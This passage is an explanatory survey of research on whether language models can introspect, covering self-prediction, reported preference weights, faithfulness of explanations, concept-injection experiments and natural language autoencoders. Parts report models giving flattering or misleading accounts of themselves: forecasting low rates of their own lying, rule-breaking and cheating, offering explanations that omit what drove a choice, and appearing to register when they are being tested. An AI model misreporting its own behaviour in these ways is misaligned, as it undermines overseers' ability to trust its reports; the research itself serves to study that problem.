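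Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself would follow a change in its behaviour. They trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts too. The training included no questions about what GPT-4o would now say. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions tracked the change rather weakly, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

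They suggest that the models do this by self-simulation. Asked for the second letter, a model may first work out "Fuji" internally and then pick out the "u". Similarly, someone can find the first letter of her answer to a crossword clue by solving the clue and looking. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this involves privileged access but don't count it as introspection in a strong sense, because the model need only run its usual process again without representing anything about that process, just as the crossword solver need not learn how she got her answer.

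Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They did no better than a simple guess at predicting the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Such texts are probably too long for a model to work out before it writes the first word.

The models also had no advantage in predicting whether something would influence them. The researchers had Llama and GPT-4o predict whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, which had trained on Llama's record, was right 76.5% of the time. Of all their tests, this comes closest to asking a model why it answers as it does.

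### Comparing a model with its near twin

A model may predict itself better than another model can simply because it resembles itself more. Similarly, a woman can often predict her identical twin's tastes better than a stranger can, without access to her twin's mind. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore tested 21 models, including some close relatives, such as versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began.

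They used pairs of sentences like "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". Researchers can measure a model's preference between two sentences, S₁ and S₂, directly from the probabilities it gives them:

preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was at most 0.25. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better the more alike the two models were, and they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. The results were similar when the models had to choose the better next word for a text.

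These models had not been trained to report on themselves. Before such training, the models in Binder and colleagues' study also did about as well as a simple guess, so the two studies agree about models without it. These results don't show whether the advantage that appeared after training would hold against a nearly identical model.

In the paper that introduced the sleeping man and the thermometer, Song and colleagues tested whether models could report their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They had four models write a factual, plain or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models judged their temperature no better than chance,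 and no better than other models that read the same sentences.

Judging its own temperature is hard for a model because the software applies the setting after the model has calculated its probabilities. The model can learn about the setting only from the words that result, which an outsider can read too. The experiment is good evidence that a plausible self-report can rest on visible text alone, but weaker evidence about whether models have access to their own calculations.

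### Random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues asked about the causes of choices, using attribute weights much as the studies of people choosing homes did. They invented 100 choosers, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each chooser five random weights between −100 and +100, one per attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser, without showing the models the weights.

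The models learned the preferences well. The weights behind their new choices correlated with the ones the researchers had picked at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with those behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For versions that had not been trained on the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

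So the models' reports depended on the weights they had learned, as tracking requires. Common sense about what people want in a flat would have been useless here, and the models could not reread their choices because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

The models' reports do not by themselves establish privileged access, because an outsider with the same 50 choices could have estimated Macbeth's weights with ordinary statistics. Someone who read that Macbeth kept turning down flats with high ceilings would conclude that he likes low ceilings, and training on the choices may have taught the models to describe him the same way. Plunkett and colleagues accept that the fine-tuning could have given the models a disposition to report the weights correctly without introspection. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge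 rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. The models were also playing characters, which makes it hard to separate knowledge of their own weights from knowledge about Macbeth.

The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. These are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes, but that figure is an average of separate correlations for each person, so the results are not strictly comparable.

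Practice also helped the models report preferences that the researchers had not instilled, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would choose. For these, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The practice had apparently taught the models more than a list of answers. But they could be drawing on common sense, since the same ideas about cereal may shape both their choices and their reports, and they may partly have learned how to use the scale.

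### Explanations that help others predict a model

Reports of weights suit only some decisions. More often, a model explains itself in a few sentences. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judged such explanations by whether they helped an observer predict the model's answers. Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, diagnoses heart disease and gives its reasons. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the diagnosis, then guesses how the first model would diagnose a similar patient who is ten years younger. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. A good explanation should show whether age affected the diagnosis.

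They measured the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% of the time with it, the gain is

(0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30,

which means that the explanation removed 30% of the predictor's mistakes.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with gains of 11% to 37%. A gain of 100% was impossible because models don't always answer the same question the same way. The researchers estimated that a perfect predictor could gain at most 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B. The gain for both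 models was about 35%, so inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall from 100%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model that belonged to another family but had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
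|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were better than another model's, by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Some of the models could use a private reasoning trace that the outsider lacked, but the Gemma models had no such trace and still had a small advantage. The advantage seems real, but it is small, since another model's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

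The outsider in this comparison also had little to go on. It was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the model's. In the earlier example, this is like replacing the tenant's explanation with one from another woman who took a similar flat. The tenant's explanation should help us predict her next choice better than the other woman's would, but a friend who had watched her choose ten flats might predict it better still. A fairer test would give the outsider many of the model's previous answers and ask it to explain the model.

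The models could also have explained their answers accurately without any record of how they reached them. A model that treats chest pain as important will probably mention it whenever someone asks about heart disease. Its explanation would come from the same general views as its answer, and would often be right for that reason.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was about 6% to 9% for leading models and highest for very small ones. In one dilemma about pedestrians, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not take active measures because the numbers were equal. With the men and women swapped, it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

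The stated principle would have kept the car going straight both times, so the explanation apparently left out what determined the model's choice. Explanations were least helpful for dilemmas of this kind, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. But when the models guessed people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education or occupation than if they differed in sex or race, so the explanations didn't generally seem to conceal prejudice.

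### Forecasts about oneself and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar reached a much more negative conclusion in *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026). They had models forecast their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure, breaking rules and cheating on programming tasks. In one, a user disputes a correct answer to an exam question, and the researchers count how often the model gives in, which might be more often in law than in chemistry. They asked each model how often it would give in for each subject, and checked whether it predicted higher rates for the subjects where it actually gave in more.

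The researchers tested 12 models, counting three of them twice because they ran them with and without reasoning. When the models had only a description of each situation, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. One problem was that many gave the same flattering answer every time. For example, Llama-3.3-70B forecast that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, so its forecasts couldn't be used to tell in which subjects it would give in more often.

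The models forecast their own behaviour better when they could see the exact test questions, but their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" also improved.

| What the model saw | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that asking a model about itself helped. When the models instead saw their own results on other parts of the test, the correlation was 0.19. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 when given the same results.

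The average of what other models said about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour even better, with a correlation of 0.35. Averaging several forecasts cancels out some of their errors, so this doesn't show that any one outsider knew more. A fairer comparison uses a single model's answers, which correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

On one test, the models behaved so similarly that there was almost nothing distinctive about each one to know, because models tend to find the same exam subjects hard. But on some tests of whether models followed rules while working as agents, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Larger models did not clearly do better, although the results are too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

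The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was to lower their forecasts of harmful behaviour. On the six evaluations where a high rate would be harmful, they forecast rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they could see the questions. A developer who wants to predict a model's behaviour would do better to ask it about AI agents in general, and better still to look at how other models behave. The other models' average measured behaviour had a correlation of 0.53 with that of the model in question.

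### Explaining one decision and forecasting many

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, while Blandfort and Pawar conclude that what models say about themselves is generic. Both could be right, because the tasks are very different. In the first study, a model explains a decision about one patient given all the facts, and a predictor applies the explanation to a nearly identical patient. In the second, the model forecasts a rate across many situations.

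Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model processing a single prompt may represent what it will do with that prompt, but doesn't calculate how often it behaves a certain way across hundreds of prompts. To find out how often it gives in to users, it would have to run through all those conversations or remember them, and models don't usually remember earlier conversations. Similarly, the tenant may know that the light made her take this flat but have little idea how often estate agents talk her into things, and her friends may have a better idea than she does. This explanation also fits the results of Binder and colleagues, whose models succeeded with single words but failed with film reviews.

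The two studies' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest, because in both, another model could have supplied most of what made a model's account useful. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more positive. It introduces a set of tests meant to separate self-knowledge from an outsider's inference, and reports that leading models do have privileged access to how they will respond, though success on one task doesn't automatically carry over to another.

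Blandfort and Pawar's result still doesn't fit well. When they showed models the exact questions, the models had no clear advantage over outsiders in forecasting their own behaviour, even though they could in principle have worked out their answer to each one. Simulating dozens of answers at once may be too difficult for them. Researchers could check by having the same models predict both single answers and overall rates on the same questions, and comparing them with the same outsiders.

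### Training models to explain themselves

If models are poor at describing themselves, developers could find out what influenced a model's answers and train it to say so. But training changes the model, so it may learn to describe how it used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar ran into this problem when they fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of forecast they had practised, but their behaviour also changed, and the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other tests.

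Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found in June that explanations can keep up with such changes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to say whether its answer to an exam question would change if someone removed a hint. The correct replies in the training data described the model as it was before training. Training aimed to reduce

explanation errors + λ × change in ordinary answers,

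where λ sets how strongly the training discourages the model from changing its ordinary answers. Its behaviour still changed somewhat. In the cases where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time.

The figure was 82% when the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63% when it said whether a user's stated role affected its refusal of a request. The 63% is not far above the 50% we might expect from guessing between the two explanations. With λ at zero, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

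The researchers then trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour. Only 53% of these explanations were also correct for Qwen. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model to answer nonsense questions in an invented vocabulary, without teaching it to explain those answers. In 90.5% of these cases, its explanations correctly described how its answer would change without the hint.

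A model that had only copied its training data could not have done this, so the reports do track current behaviour, possibly through self-simulation. Smith and Miller objected that a person who has read only one version of a scene has to imagine her reaction to the other. But a model given the whole question could perhaps work out its answer with and without the hint and compare the two. That comparison would show whether the hint made a difference, but not how.

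A hint is an unusually simple cause, and success with hints may not carry over to other causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, mention an earlier training method that brought an improvement of 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 points with a more general set of questions. They looked for causes that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code with a function called randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" apparently misled it, since it made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

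The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases and on questions about hints, which their training had not included. Karvonen and colleagues call this self-explanation, but they don't claim it involves introspection or privileged access. The models may have learned what tends to influence language models in general.

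*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model with a separate channel, called the observer, that learns to answer checkable questions about how the model behaves as an assistant. The observer did better than outside models trained on the same data, and the paper concludes that privileged access probably contributed. But the observer learned only from outputs that anyone could see, so it may just be unusually good at predicting them. To find out whether it can describe anything beyond those outputs, researchers would have to change something inside the model and see whether the observer reports it.

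## Checking a language model's reports against its internal activity

Researchers can record and change a language model's activations, so they can compare what it writes about its own workings with what happens inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features contributed to the answer.

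"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations side by side. One estimated the size of the answer and the other worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model instead described the method that children learn at school.

| | What the researchers traced | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5 | 6 + 9 = 15, so carry the 1 |
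| The rest | Something near 36 plus something near 60 is somewhere near 92 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
| Answer | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 | 95 |

The model's account is partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9. But it described carrying a 1 and adding the tens, whereas the researchers had traced a rough estimate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without those explanations to guide it. If so, it would probably have given the same explanation whatever method it had used, which would mean the explanation doesn't track the method.

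The tracing may also be wrong, because it describes the substitute and not Claude itself. So Lindsey and colleagues changed features in Claude to see whether its output changed as they expected. Claude used the same last-digit feature to date an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* to 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced that feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude wrote 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature does what they thought. But they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts leave out most of what the model does.

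Tracing a model's internal activity sometimes supports what it writes. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step in its written reasoning. When Claude needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of it.

All these accounts describe a process. A model could also report a state, such as representing the idea of bread, or a cause, such as the low rent that made it recommend a flat. Like people, a model might be able to report its states but not processes or causes.

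### Injecting a concept

To test reports of states, Lindsey, who also led the arithmetic study, put known concepts into models' activations and asked whether they noticed anything. For the concept of bread, the method works like this:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents bread.
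2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the bread pattern at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it.

In symbols, the bread pattern is

v = a(bread) − average a(other words),

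and the injection changes the activations *h* at the chosen layer to

h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model wrote coherently, said it detected an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

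A "yes" is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose that researchers inject a concept on half the trials, and that Claude says yes to 20% of the injections and to nothing else. When it says no, the chance that they injected something is still

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44,

only slightly lower than the 50% we started with.

In one failure, with "ocean" injected, Claude denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the response and Claude stopped answering the question. When the injection was at later layers, Claude sometimes wrote the word before remarking on how strange that was.

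An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking Claude unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and it did not answer yes more often. Claude might also have answered yes because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. But when Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of the injections.

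Claude did much worse without the explanation of the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. But only 2 of its 50 answers after an injection hinted at the right concept.

### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey counts a model's report of an internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

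- *Accuracy*: the report is true.
- *Grounding*: the report depends on the state.
- *Internality*: the state affects the report from within, and not just through text the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning bread could otherwise read its own words and conclude that it has bread on its mind.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state, and its report comes from that.

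The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while pushing its activations towards the word "love". It might start with "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that is now the most likely next word. Its report would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the model need not have registered anything about itself. Lindsey asked whether there *was* an injected thought, because making a word more likely doesn't by itself produce a "yes". But a "yes" is only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, as Lindsey accepts.

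Another of Lindsey's experiments tested how Claude judges whether it meant to say something. Lindsey gave Claude a sentence and wrote Claude's reply for it, using only the unrelated word "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the bread pattern while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude was more likely to say it had meant to, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the reply did not have this effect.

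Claude's answer about what it had intended therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, which Lindsey had manipulated. The reason it gave was false, much like the reasons people gave for choosing a face they had actually rejected.

### Tests that a model can pass without introspection

Singh and colleagues argued in May 2026 that such results fall short of introspection in a strong sense. They say the model must have privileged access to something beyond the text in front of it, and its report must come from a representation *about* its own processing, which they call second-order computation. They compare this to a computer program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them.

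Some tests fail the first condition. In one, Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations as it read short statements, such as one about telling a crying baby that you love her, and used the activations to sort the statements into two groups. The model then saw some statements labelled by group and had to label new ones. It did quite well, which suggested that it had access to its own activations. But Singh and colleagues found that, in one version of the test, a simple classifier did at least as well using only the model's initial encoding of the words, before any further processing. In another version, they changed the groups so that the labels no longer matched the meaning of the statements, and the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

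Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without an injection. But in Lindsey's trials, the model's activations were unusual exactly when someone had injected a concept, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, without representing anything about its own processing.

Singh and colleagues therefore added trials without an injection, in which they began the prompt with a long string of instructions such as "You are obsessed with apples". When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they often answered "injection". This test was a little unfair, because a model that had detected the strange prompt had no accurate answer to choose. But both models also did badly when they could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama did about as well as chance and tended to answer "injection", while Qwen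 tended to answer "nothing".

A strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so these models may have been responding to something unusual there, but they could not reliably tell where it came from. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude Opus 4.1 this way because only Anthropic has access to its activations.

### Mostly apples

A model might also detect an injection without being able to tell which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54% of its coherent replies. It named the right concept no more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither model claimed to detect anything in the trials without an injection, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

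Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (75%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Qwen seems to default to "apple", since it gives the word a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word". The wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the concepts the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we might expect "bread" to lead to wrong guesses like "cake".

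Wrong guesses alone can't settle this, because a model that did have access to the concept on some trials would probably name it correctly on those trials. Lederman and Mahowald therefore ran other tests. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. With injections at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43.

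Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance and then have to come up with its content in some other way. The injection makes the model more likely to write "bread", which is sometimes enough to overcome its preference for "apple". A correct answer would then be much like the one about love in Lindsey's example. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which the signal that something has happened is real but the account of what it was is made up.

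Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, an injection led it to say in 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the effect seems real, but we can't take every "yes" as a detection.

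Another experiment replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok", with an out-of-place word such as "Bread". This never led either model to falsely report an injection. So not every oddity in the text produces a false report, although one strange word is much milder than a string of instructions to be obsessed with apples.

### How a model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that produce the "yes". They found features, which they call gates, that favour answering "No" by default. An injection activates many features in earlier layers that weaken the gates. When the researchers kept the injection but restored the gates' normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied mostly on other parts of the model, in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald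 found.

The ability to detect injections seems to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, so its reports did not track injections. In another family of models, the ability first appeared when developers trained the model to favour the better of two replies. Some of the training also seems to hide the ability. When the researchers weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma may therefore have denied some of the earlier injections because training had made it reluctant to claim any inner states.

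Yes-or-no questions remain a problem because other researchers have found that injections can push some models towards "yes" in general. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking the model where the injection was. The model read ten labelled words while the team injected a concept at one of the words or at none. It then had to give that word's label or answer "none". The team took its answer from the first thing it would write, so it could not have learned anything from its own reply.

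| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would give 10%. These rates are for the concepts the models had located best in earlier trials, so they would be lower for concepts in general.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of components. One group affects whether the models report a position at all, and the other helps select which position they report. When the researchers made the second group attend to a different word, the models tended to report that word's position. But when the researchers returned the first group to its normal state, the models mostly stopped reporting a position, even if the second group still carried the information.

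They reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. They think it meets Lindsey's criteria if a change inside the model causes the report by an internal route and the model doesn't just translate the change directly into words. Their evidence that the model isn't translating directly is the two groups of components.

This reply is reasonable under Lindsey's definition of introspection. It doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter condition, because a two-stage mechanism need not represent anything about the model's own processing. They point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large, and be right every time. They would be more convinced by a signal that the model also used for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence when its processing had gone wrong.

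Locating an injection may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Classifier | Model's own answer |
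|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| After its main training | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The early model answered no better than chance, although its activations contained nearly all the information it needed to answer correctly. Even before training, when the model's parameters were random, the classifier was right 37% of the time. An injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network even when the network has learned nothing. The model later learns to report the injection, perhaps by using the same trace, though Rubin and colleagues did not show that it does. A model that can report injections may have no access to anything else in its processing, such as how it adds 36 and 59.

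### Reports of what drives a choice

Few of these experiments deal with causes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) returned to the invented characters with random preferences. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, but never to describe the preferences. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those behind its choices. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

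So the model learned to choose according to its preferences before it could report them. Atkinson and colleagues think training moved the preferences to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce reports could use them. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, its reports became much more accurate.

They then examined whether models that report accurately differ internally from those that don't. They made 32 pairs of models and trained both models in each pair on the same choices by one new character. One model in each pair reported the weights accurately and the other did not. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then measured how similar the two sets of contributions were. A score of 1 would mean the same components mattered in the same proportions. The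 average was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others.

This is better evidence about causes than an accurate report alone, because it suggests that the reports and the choices partly depend on the same stored preferences. However, all the accurate models were built on the later version of Qwen and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the score may partly reflect some other difference between the versions. The reports also describe what a character generally prefers, so they may still come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a particular choice.

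### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also skip the model's own report and have software describe its activations. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do this with two adapted copies of the model. One copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short phrases about it. The other reads only those phrases and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The usual score is

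1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean).

A perfect system would score 1, and one that ignored the activations and always guessed the mean would score 0. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led Anthropic to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

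In October 2026, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good score shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. A waiter asked to take a drink to "the doctor by the window" may find the right guest even if she is actually a vet. The second copy of the model can likewise use a false phrase to rebuild an activation. Anthropic keeps the descriptions readable by first training the system on summaries that Claude wrote and then penalising it for drifting from that style, but this doesn't ensure that the descriptions are true.

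For example, the software may describe Claude as believing that someone is testing it. Anthropic compared tests with ordinary use and made the test prompts more realistic, and the descriptions changed as expected. This shows that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use. But the difference could be a response to artificial wording or a typical test-question layout, since these also differ between tests and ordinary use and would also change as the prompts became more realistic.

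A true description of a state may not explain the model's answer, because the state may not have affected that answer. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the software's description of Claude's state mentioned "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time.

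In another case, the description said that Claude would get a reward for even numbers. When researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" and altered the activations to match, Claude's answers changed too. Anthropic took this as evidence that the description had revealed a belief behind Claude's choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change may have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. If a tenant prefers a bright flat but takes another after hearing that the first is damp, we learn that damp matters to her, but not why she preferred the bright flat.
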